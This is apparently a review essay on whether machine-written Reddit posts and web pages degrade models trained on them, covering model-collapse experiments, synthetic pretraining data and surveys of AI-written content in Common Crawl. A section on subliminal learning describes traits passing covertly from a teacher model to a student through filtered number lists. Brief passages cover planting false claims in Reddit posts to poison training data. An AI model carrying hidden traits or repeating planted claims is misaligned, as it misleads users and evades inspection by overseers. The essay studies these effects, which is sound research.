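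GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" stories are machine-written. They use a small vocabulary and simple plots, so there is much less rare material to lose than in a collection of Reddit posts. The same researchers found a more worrying result with pictures of faces. Accumulation greatly slowed the decline, but the error kept rising. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. This looks like the loss of the tail that the theory predicts, even though the experiment avoided complete collapse.

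Old machine-written text does not seem to be better training data than new machine-written text. Drayson and colleagues held the human share of their training data constant and replaced half of the latest model's output with output from earlier generations, which made very little difference. They present this as contradicting Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but both results make sense if accumulating data helps because it keeps the original text and increases the total amount.

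On a real platform, people also keep writing. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, added new human text in every round but had the latest model rewrite all the text from earlier rounds. The human share of the training data therefore fell from 100% to 50% in the second round and to about 15% in the sixth. Even so, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six rounds. This agrees with the theoretical conclusion in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that models tend to collapse when they have too little natural data.

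### Reddit posts, tweets and Wikipedia paragraphs

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, came closest to reproducing what happens on a social media site. They used two sets of Reddit posts, two sets of tweets and one set of Wikipedia paragraphs. The texts were between 20 and 200 tokens long, except in one of the sets of tweets. Each round added both human-written and machine-written text, and the researchers varied the machine-written share, $r$, of the new text.

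The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 human texts. They used it to generate $4000r$ new texts, which they put into a pool with $4000(1-r)$ new human ones. In each later round, they trained a fresh model on 4,000 texts drawn from the whole pool, then added its output in the same proportion. They picked each fresh model at random from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM-1.7B and Falcon3-1B. They continued for 20 generations and repeated every experiment five times.

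To measure changes across generations, the researchers took 250 texts from each. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored each text's quality from 0 to 100. The researchers measured variety by how much the texts differed in meaning, using numerical representations from another model. The next table gives the results for the 100M_tweets set, which contains two million tweets from before GPT-3's release in June 2020, and compares the shares with those that Pangram's data imply for Reddit.

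| Machine-written share, $r$ | Machine-written texts added per round | Quality and variety after 20 generations | Similar figure for Reddit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 (6.3%) | 250 | almost unchanged | about 7% of words, in items over 50 words |
| 1/8 (12.5%) | 500 | some loss | 12% of submissions, 13% of items over 250 words |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | more loss | none |
| 1/2 and above | 2,000 or more | most loss, with little difference between shares | none |

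If the results for tweets also apply to Reddit, the share of machine-written text on Reddit as a whole is near the level that had little effect, but the share in submissions and longer posts is near the level where losses began. However, the losses at a machine-written share of 1/8 built up over 20 generations of training, and only about four generations have passed since ChatGPT appeared.

The result at 1/16 also doesn't rule out a loss of rare material. Something that appears in one post in a thousand would be missing from 78% of random samples of 250 posts even if the model still produced it at that rate. The measurements could detect output becoming generally duller or more uniform, but not the loss of an obscure fact or expression.

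The two Reddit sets gave different results. Webis_reddit contains about 1.5 million posts from an older collection made for summarization research, and models trained on it lost quality and variety as the machine-written share increased. Reddit_submissions contains about 1.2 million submissions from 50 subreddits chosen for their quality, and models trained on it lost little. The choice of subreddits probably matters as much as the choice of website.

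Quality scores from a language model need some caution. In a test on a set of stories, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings. Its instructions also reserved the top scores for complex topics and advanced vocabulary, so a funny or helpful Reddit post in plain language might score badly. The researchers mainly compared scores with those from the first generation, which reduces this problem, but a change in style could still look like a change in quality.

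To find out what makes some text more vulnerable, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters that differed in subject and style. They ran two chains on each cluster, one with a machine-written share of 1/8 and the other with 1/4. They then used regression to relate the losses after 20 generations to six properties of the human text.

- Clusters with a more varied vocabulary lost more quality and more variety. This was the most consistent result.
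- Clusters with longer texts lost more quality.
- Clusters that covered a wider range of meanings lost less quality.
- Clusters that the judge had rated higher at the start lost less quality and less variety.

By this account, the subreddits most at risk would be those with a lot of slang and in-jokes about a narrow subject. Machine-written posts may be rarer there, since Sun and colleagues suggest that chatbots imitate such language badly. But the regressions show only correlations, so deliberately changing one property may not have the same effect. The researchers also sorted posts by quality in a separate test. According to the paper's text, quality had little effect on how fast either Reddit set deteriorated, although a figure caption says that higher quality helped.

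### Does damage spread from Reddit to other text?

Developers train on many sources at once, so problems in Reddit text might affect how a model writes about everything else. Kovač and colleagues trained models on combined clusters from Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia. They then had the models generate each kind of text separately and tested whether properties of the human text from one source predicted losses in another.

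Of the 21 statistically significant effects, 18 were within one source. For example, the vocabulary of Reddit posts predicted losses in generated Reddit posts. The other three were across sources. The experiment tested 36 possible effects within a source and 72 across sources, so at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four across sources. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that effects spread between sources.

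This is partly reassuring, because a model could get worse at imitating Reddit posts while its encyclopedia-style writing stayed about the same. But it also means that mixing Reddit into a huge corpus may not fully protect a model's Reddit-like output. Machine-written Reddit text could affect that output even if it made up only 0.2% of the whole corpus.

But the researchers varied the properties of the human text in each source and gave all three the same machine-written share, so they did not test whether contaminating Reddit alone causes damage elsewhere. They also measured style and variety, which are easier for a model to keep separate than facts. If a model learns a false claim about a medicine from planted Reddit posts, it may well repeat it in an encyclopedia article.

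### More than one model

Most experiments, like most of the theorems, study a single line of models, in which each model trains on output from earlier ones. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of models training on one another's output.

The available results suggest that mixing models helps less than one might expect if their errors were independent. In a pilot experiment, Kovač and colleagues increased the number of models in each generation from one to twenty, and a larger machine-written share still did more damage. Liu and Han had groups of three models write into a common pool and then train on it. In one group, two models collapsed when all three shared a seed, which made the pool's text less varied too, while all three stayed varied with separate seeds. In another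 group, the average meaning of the text drifted about as far with separate seeds as with a shared one. Mixing models did not stop this slow drift, although it might have been faster with one model.

### Changes in bias

A model can become more biased before its general ability falls much. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then completed each biography from its first 30 tokens, and they trained it on the completed biographies, in which about half the text was machine-written. They repeated this for five rounds, training the same model further each time.

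The researchers tested how unequally the model recognized the professions of men and women. Their gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and to 19.4 by the fifth. Accuracy on MMLU, the academic exam, barely changed in the first round but fell from 42% to 32% by the fifth. Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data. The improvement therefore mainly shows that the biographies were becoming easier to predict, and is little evidence of how well the model predicted human text.

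Some of the increase in bias may not come from machine-written text. Training on the original human biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2, a slightly larger increase than in the first machine-written round. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, while MMLU accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing.

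Political bias does not always increase either. Kovač and colleagues repeated their experiment with tweets by US senators, mixing left-wing and right-wing tweets in different proportions. Generated tweets became more neutral over time, mostly because neutral ones replaced extreme ones. The average for strongly left-wing or right-wing sets moved toward the center, but moderately left-wing sets moved further left and moderately right-wing sets became left-wing on average. A developer who knew only that some of the data were machine-written could not predict the direction of the change.

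### From small experiments to real training

All of these researchers except Gerstgrasser and colleagues fine-tuned models that were already pretrained. Kovač and colleagues fine-tuned each model after the first on at most about 800,000 tokens of posts, far less text than was used to pretrain it. A few thousand posts can largely determine how a fine-tuned model writes, so fine-tuning probably exaggerates changes in style compared with pretraining, where Reddit text is a small part of the data.

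These experiments may also understate damage to knowledge, because most of them fine-tuned a fresh copy of a clean model in each generation. When Proskurina and colleagues compared the two methods, MMLU accuracy after five rounds was 39% if they restarted from the clean model each time and 32% if they kept training the same one. A developer who pretrains a new model on contaminated text has no clean copy to restart from, but has far more human text.

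The models in these experiments are much weaker than the chatbots used to write Reddit posts. A model with 125 million parameters makes obvious mistakes within a sentence or two, and the next model learns them from its output. ChatGPT's mistakes are rarer and harder to notice, so quality should fall more slowly from one generation to the next. The effect on variety is less certain, because developers train chatbots to give a particular kind of answer, which could make their posts more uniform than the output of the unmodified models in most of these experiments. In theory, poor synthetic data also often does more harm to larger models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such trend, but their largest model was tiny by current standards.

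Most of the experiments also left out the selection that users, moderators and developers apply to Reddit text. That selection would probably filter out an answer about church towers that contains a list of jackrabbits. It should make real contamination less harmful than unselected output, though it won't help with fluent posts that are subtly wrong. Automatic filtering is not always enough, since Liu and Han discarded half of the generated texts and still saw rapid collapse with the reused seed.

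These experiments differ most from training on Reddit in the amount of machine-written text. The most dramatic failures occurred when it made up all or nearly all of the training data, apart from the prompts. No developer using Reddit is in that position. The runs by Kovač and colleagues in which 1/16 or 1/8 of the data was machine-written are much more relevant, and the damage in those ranged from almost none to moderate.

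### Choosing training text with a detector

If machine-written text does harm a model, a developer could try to remove it or learn less from it. Drayson and colleagues tested this using a detector that estimates the probability $q_i$ that text $i$ is machine-written. They then drew a new training set in which the chance of picking each text was proportional to

$$w_i = (1-q_i)^b$$

where the exponent $b$ corrects for the detector's tendency to call too many texts machine-written. A text that looked human could appear up to ten times, while one that looked machine-written would rarely appear at all. The method does not require a yes-or-no decision about each text, so a human text with a middling score still has some chance of getting in.

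Given one human and one machine-written text, the detector correctly picked out the machine-written one 98.6% of the time on familiar kinds of text, and 94.3% of the time when the subjects were new and the machine text came from GPT-4. Over nine rounds, models trained on all the available text got worse, while those trained on the weighted selection did not. When half of the available text was human, the weighted selection gave better results than the human text alone. The researchers take this as evidence that some synthetic data is useful. That may be true, but their method also drew a training set three times as large as the human part, so the models probably saw many of the human texts more than once.

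Detecting machine-written text is easier in this experiment than it would be on Reddit. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, were not disguised, and made up at least half of the total. Machine-written posts are much rarer on Reddit, so false positives would make up a larger share of what a detector marked down.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a model is unusually confident when predicting text it wrote itself, so they changed training to ignore every token to which the model already gives a probability above a set threshold, such as 0.9. The model then learns mainly from words it predicts less confidently. In their experiments, models trained this way tolerated about 2.3 times as much machine-written text before collapsing. The method doesn't require labeling texts as human or machine-written, so it doesn't wrongly exclude anyone's posts. But it relies on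 a model's confidence in its own text, and most machine-written text on Reddit comes from other companies' chatbots.

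## What a single round of training on synthetic or low-quality text does

Experiments with repeated training show how damage can build up over many generations of models. A company that trains its next model on this year's Reddit posts runs only one round, so single-round experiments are closer to its situation. Many of them also use far more text than the repeated-training experiments, because the researchers were trying to build better models. In single-round experiments, machine-written text often improves a model, and human-written text sometimes makes one worse.

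### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a small chatbot, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to produce three kinds of synthetic text: Common Crawl pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, Common Crawl pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on keywords from the crawl.

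The researchers compared these texts, alone and in mixtures, with unfiltered Common Crawl. They measured each model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on a varied set of English texts.

| Training text | Result compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | no better |
| Textbooks only | clearly worse |
| One-third rephrased pages | the same loss 5 to 10 times sooner, in long training runs |
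| Two-thirds rephrased pages | about as good as one-third |
| One-third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | worse |

In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was around 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs toward 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so 30% is approximate.

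These results bear on the theory of strong model collapse, in which a fixed share of synthetic data sets a floor under a model's error. Kang and colleagues estimated such floors by fitting the formula

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

to the losses of about 700 models. Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Every mixture that included synthetic text had a lower estimated floor than Common Crawl alone, and the mixture with one-third Wikipedia-style text had the lowest.

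The researchers conclude that including synthetic data doesn't always make a model worse, which seems right for rephrased text. But they extrapolated the floors far beyond the sizes they tested. The theory also assumes that the real data match the test text, and unfiltered web pages don't match it exactly either. The textbook results looked more like the theory's predictions, so the researchers call their evidence on collapse mixed.

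Text from Llama 3 8B was better for training than text from the 3B version, but text from the 70B version was no better than the 8B's, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. Machine-written Reddit posts may therefore not become better training data just because people use better chatbots.

Unfiltered Common Crawl is a weak baseline, since developers normally filter it. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared eight established rewriting methods against DCLM, the filtered web corpus from DataComp-LM. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half from educational web pages. DCLM alone gave an average benchmark score of 13.8. One method clearly beat it, two roughly matched it, and five, including rewriting in the style of Wikipedia, did worse.

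### Synthetic text made to a plan

In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports larger gains from BeyondWeb, its own corpus of rephrased text. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks when 40% of its training text was synthetic, compared with 56.6% for a model trained only on web text. It reached the web model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion.

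Part of this gain probably comes from choosing better pages to rewrite. BeyondWeb starts from a selected part of DCLM, while the comparison model trained on RedPajama, a web corpus with little filtering. BeyondWeb led by 2.6 points over another synthetic corpus that also starts from selected pages.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, uses no ordinary web text. The researchers had models write SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, mostly based on passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They randomly varied the type, difficulty, style and imagined user of the questions to keep them from becoming too similar. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models trained on SYNTH would not learn to answer everything with confidence.

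They then trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data: SYNTH, English Wikipedia, or educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even though the other two had received extra training in answering questions.

Those were weak baselines. The Wikipedia model went through the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, and both web models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, the academic exam. Neither had trained on a broad, filtered crawl. When Niklaus and colleagues trained models on SYNTH and on DCLM, the SYNTH model scored 10.0 and the DCLM model 13.8. They trained their models for much less time and used different tests, which may explain some of the disagreement. SYNTH shows that a fully synthetic corpus can produce a useful small model, but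 not that it is generally better than good web text.

### Why this does not vindicate bot posts

Nobody controls bot posts the way the builders of these corpora controlled their text. The builders chose the source pages, so most of the facts came from something a person had written. They told the model what form to write in, then trained models on the results and kept the methods that worked. A bot on Reddit may have no source, and its owner wants karma or sales rather than useful training data.

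Even synthetic text designed for training can fail if it is repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues asked two small models to turn web pages into math problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its opening lines rarely repeated, and models trained on its text scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, although the two models also differ in other ways. Original web text was still useful. A half-and-half mixture of web text and synthetic tutorials scored 14.3, compared with 12.3 for tutorials alone.

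The synthetic text most like a bot's reply is a model's continuation of a page in the same style. DatologyAI found that when original text is scarce, such continuations help only slightly more than repeating the original pages. Niklaus and colleagues got a better result. A mixture of half continuations and half educational pages scored 13.7, while educational pages alone scored 11.8. A model with only 1 billion parameters wrote these continuations, so fluent but unremarkable machine-written text does not necessarily do harm, even as half of the training data. But the model continued educational pages that a classifier had rated highly, and a continuation of a Reddit argument may be much less informative.

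### What a few human examples add

Human text can also have value that synthetic text lacks. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to check facts against a passage or answer questions about it. They kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human-written ones with examples from GPT-3.5, now an old model. Across eight datasets, replacing up to 90% usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. Replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved performance.

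They also estimated how many synthetic examples a few human ones are worth. They fitted the performance $y$ of models trained on $x$ synthetic examples to the curve

$$y = a_0 + a_1\log x$$

and then added 200 human examples. If performance rose to $y^*$, the equivalent number of synthetic examples was $\exp((y^*-a_0)/a_1)$. Because the curve flattens, even a small gain can take a great many extra synthetic examples. The median estimate was about 17,000 for one fact-checking dataset and 37,000 for a set of questions about fairy tales, but only 237 for another fact-checking dataset, where performance had nearly stopped improving.

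The test examples were written by humans, so models trained on human text might have scored better because they had learned the annotators' habits. To check this, Ashok and May trained models on some fact-checking datasets and tested them on another, and still found that more synthetic data meant worse results. A lack of variety in the synthetic data did not explain the gap either, because some of the synthetic sets had fewer duplicates than the human ones.

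The machine-written share of Reddit posts is far below 90%, so a Reddit corpus is nowhere near the steep part of this decline. The experiment also tested fine-tuning on narrow tasks, and its numbers would not carry over directly to pretraining. The more useful lesson for developers is that even a modest amount of text known to be written by humans can be worth keeping, which is a reason to value the old Reddit archives.

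### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether social media content that people call brain rot also harms models. They used a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways.

- By engagement, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
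- By content, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, and high-quality tweets, which served as the control. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time.

The researchers took four chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on 1.22 million tokens of junk tweets, control tweets or a mixture of the two. They then briefly instruction-tuned each model, which means fine-tuning it on requests and good responses. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, including a version that had the instruction tuning but no tweets. The reasoning test uses school science questions, and the long-text test measures how well a model finds information hidden in long passages. The risk score measures compliance with harmful requests, so lower is better.

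| Junk definition and test | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Engagement: long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Engagement: risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Content: reasoning | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Content: long texts | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |
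| Content: risk | 61.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 |

Training only on junk tweets clearly hurt reasoning and the use of long texts, but when a fifth of the tweets were junk, scores were almost the same as with none. When junk was defined by content, even 80% junk did little damage to either ability.

The results on safety and personality are harder to interpret. High-quality tweets alone raised the risk score from 61 to 84, so junk does not explain most of the increase. On a personality test, the model's psychopathy score rose from 2 to 76 after training on short, popular tweets, but also to 40 after training on long tweets that nobody had engaged with. Further training on almost any narrow set of text can disturb a finished chat model's behavior.

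In most of its wrong answers on the reasoning test, the model had not reasoned before answering, as one might expect after training on very short texts. But length was not the whole explanation. When the researchers selected tweets by popularity alone, the model trained on popular tweets scored 54 on reasoning, compared with 71 for the one trained on tweets without engagement. This casts doubt on using votes as a sign of quality when building a corpus. Dolma's rules may well avoid the problem, because its minimum of three votes is a much weaker filter than 500 interactions and it also drops short comments. Still, a developer who wants to keep only Reddit's most popular comments should test whether that helps.

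Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made its errors worse, while criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped a good deal. Ten times as much instruction tuning recovered part of the loss, and further pretraining on clean web text recovered less. After the best repair, the model was still 17 points below its original level on reasoning and 9 points below on long texts.

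The researchers describe the damage as persistent, but the clean pretraining used at most 2.4 million tokens, only twice the amount of junk. Developers pretrain on trillions of tokens, so clean pretraining at a more usual scale might repair much more of the damage. The researchers say the effect also appears with lower learning rates and in larger models, but caution that it may be specific to Twitter. No independent replication seems to have appeared so far.

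Much of the junk was also written by people. Most of the period covered by the tweets was before ChatGPT's release, although the researchers did not separate people from bots. Removing the machine-written tweets would probably have left most of the junk in place. Similarly, a Reddit corpus without bot posts could still be poor training data.

### Traits that pass between models unnoticed

Machine-written text may also affect a model in ways that no reader could notice. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy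 of the same model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than before.

The standard explanation relies on the two models starting from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, the teacher's output then changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's output, its parameters change by

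$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves somewhat toward it, even if the input is only a list of numbers. This guarantee no longer holds if the two models start with different parameters, because the same change in output can then correspond to quite different parameter changes.

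Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They ran many versions of the number experiment on small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the typical increase was 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but in this set-up it was far stronger with one.

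The effect also seems fragile. Nief and colleagues taught a model to prefer wolves by training it on lists of numbers. The model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only about 13% without them, close to the original 9%. They found no transfer when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the parameters of a much smaller model, so this point is unsettled.

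Reddit posts are unlikely to pass on such traits. They come from many different chatbots, people edit some of them, and they make up a small part of any corpus, whereas the students in the number experiments trained only on one teacher's output. A model pretrained from scratch also starts from new parameters, so it doesn't share a base even with its developer's own earlier chatbot. Transmission could still happen, since Tang and colleagues cite two groups who passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text. But false claims that bots state openly are probably a more serious problem than hidden preferences.

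### How scraped bot posts compare

None of these experiments used machine-written posts scraped from Reddit, though tests on real web crawls that contain machine-written pages come closer. How well the single-round results apply to Reddit depends on how closely its machine-written posts resemble the text used in the experiments.

| | Designed synthetic data | Human junk | Scraped bot posts |
|---|---|---|---|
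| Accuracy | usually based on a source text, though the model can still add errors | often exaggerated or false in sensational posts, and unchecked in popular ones | varies from correct answers to invented experiences, usually with no source |
| Variety | builders vary the subjects and formats, but templates can still repeat | many writers and subjects, often in very short posts | many prompts and several chatbots, but similar phrasing and repeated sales pitches |
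| Selection | builders choose the sources and test the effect on models | users reward what is popular or entertaining | posters pursue their own aims, and votes and moderators remove only some of the results |

The comparison suggests that bot posts will be worse training data than text designed for training, even when the same chatbot wrote both. But bot posts are not necessarily worse than the human posts around them.

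The effect also depends on the proportion of junk in the training data. *It's All Training* cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store only a twentieth as much useful knowledge when its training data contain seven parts junk to one part useful text. Among Reddit posts of more than 50 words in 2026, the ratio was closer to one part machine-written text to thirteen parts human text, and some of the machine-written text is useful. A single round of training on that mix is unlikely to noticeably damage a model's general ability, though planted claims about little-discussed products remain the exception.

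## What real web crawls show

A developer who trains on a recent web crawl in effect repeats the single-round experiments without the controls. The machine-written text is already mixed in, unlabeled, and comes from whatever chatbots people used. Common Crawl is open to anyone, so researchers can measure how much of this text it contains and train models on it. Several groups have measured the amount and agree that it is now large, but very few have trained models on the crawl, and their results don't settle whether the machine-written text does harm.

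### How much of the web is machine-written

In the largest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026, excluding pages with less than 500 characters of text. They estimate that 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from about 2% in February 2023. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

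The machine-written share depends a lot on the kind of site. It was 11.6% on the most linked sites, about 900 in all, including Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least linked, such as those for a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. It was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. A corpus builder who favored well-known institutions would therefore collect much less machine-written text than one who took everything.

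Detector errors are a bigger problem on web pages than on Reddit. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on Open Pangram, a free detector related to Pangram's commercial one, and set it to flag 1% of human-written test texts. On real pages from before 2022, when chatbot text was very rare, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly mistakes. The commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 such pages, and Open Pangram had flagged neither. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) suggests that this happens because detectors work well mainly on clean prose, while web pages have complex markup and come in many genres. Open Pangram's false positives also clustered within sites, which would happen if page templates were triggering them.

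Visokay and colleagues corrected for these errors much as one would for Reddit, but separately for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. The old pages gave them good estimates of the false positive rate. They had to estimate the detector's sensitivity from benchmark texts, because nobody has a labeled set of recent web pages. Open Pangram caught about 73% of the machine-written texts in the English benchmarks.

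The result depends heavily on that figure. For pages entirely in English, the corrected estimate is 32.8%, which at these error rates implies that the detector flagged about 27% of them. The same flags would imply a prevalence of 26% if the detector caught 90% of today's machine-written pages, or 40% if it caught 60%, so the published interval of 32.2% to 33.4% looks too narrow. The researchers also ran a second detector on English pages, but it doesn't help much because it could hardly tell machine-written from human text on real web pages. The steep rise since 2023 is much more certain than the exact level.

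### Why other surveys give 9% or 50%

Pew Research Center also ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages and got a much lower figure. According to a draft of its 2026 essay, 9% of English-language pages in a June 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI authorship.

Language can't explain the difference, because machine-written text is more common on English pages. Two more months of growth would add only about two percentage points. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew did not correct for detector errors, but a correction using their own error rates would lower Pew's 9% to about 7%. The most likely explanation is that Pew required stronger evidence before it counted a page as machine-written, and so missed more of them. If the true figure was 33% and Pew had no false positives, it would have reported 9% by catching only about a quarter of the machine-written pages. The two surveys also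 differed in which short pages they included, which may have contributed.

The surveys' results are more consistent on where machine-written text appears. In both, it is about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and much rarer on .edu and .gov sites.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the age of the pages, since a 2026 crawl contains many old and new ones. Pew flagged about 34% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. If the dated pages were typical, only about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were that recent. They may well not be, since blogs and news sites usually date their pages while shops and restaurants often don't.

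The marketing agency Graphite counts only new pages, and only articles and list articles ("listicles"). According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language items of at least 100 words from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite used three commercial detectors to find articles in which most of the text appeared to be machine-written or AI-assisted. The share of such articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near half from early 2025. Businesses publish these kinds of page in bulk to attract visitors from search engines, so the figures probably overstate the share among new pages in general.

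| Survey | Pages counted | Detectors | Machine-written or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages, any language, August 2026 | mainly Open Pangram, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages only in English, August 2026 | the same | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, June 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | those dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram, uncorrected | about 34% |
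| Graphite, in Axios | new English articles and listicles, since early 2025 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | about 50% |

The machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising despite Graphite's plateau in new articles. If half of new articles are machine-written, each year's articles still raise the share among all articles online. That rise should slow as the share approaches half, but Visokay and colleagues found that the rise across the whole web had sped up. Presumably people are now also using chatbots to write other kinds of page, such as product descriptions, or to rewrite old pages.

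None of these figures applies to Reddit. Common Crawl's crawler cannot reach many social media platforms, and a thread it does capture counts as one page no matter how many people wrote it. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) notes that Common Crawl also misses some paywalled sites, where people presumably write most of the text.

In browser-extension data from 2026, about 4% of Reddit items longer than 50 words were fully machine-written, and 13% of those longer than 250 words. The web figure also includes edited text, so the gap between Reddit and the web is smaller than it looks. Even so, a developer who replaced recent Reddit posts with recent web pages would probably end up with more machine-written text.

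### What gets from a crawl into a corpus

A training corpus usually combines many crawls, so recent ones make up only part of it. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, roughly 8% of pages would be written or edited by machine in a corpus that took equal amounts of English text from every month between January 2019 and August 2026, compared with 33% in the last crawl alone. Adding older crawls would reduce the share further. Some popular corpora avoid the problem almost entirely; DCLM, for example, uses no crawls from after 2022.

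Filtering seems to help less. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two heavily filtered corpora made from Common Crawl. In both, the estimated probability of machine-written text was flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the average educational score of those pages hardly changed from year to year.

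A more extreme test uses generated nonsense, which some website owners feed to AI companies' crawlers because they object to them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran several hundred such pages from Common Crawl through copies of three standard filtering pipelines. The results for one site were as follows.

| Pipeline | Archived nonsense pages kept | Ordinary crawled pages kept |
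|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 6.1% | 15.3% |
| DCLM | 5.9% | 0.2% |

The filters removed at least 94% of the nonsense, but they also removed most ordinary pages. Much of that second loss occurred because all three corpora are in English and only 28% of the ordinary pages were. Among English pages, the FineWeb and C4 pipelines each kept nonsense about a tenth as often as ordinary text. The DCLM pipeline kept nonsense more often than ordinary pages, but its 0.2% is only about four pages out of 1,904, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

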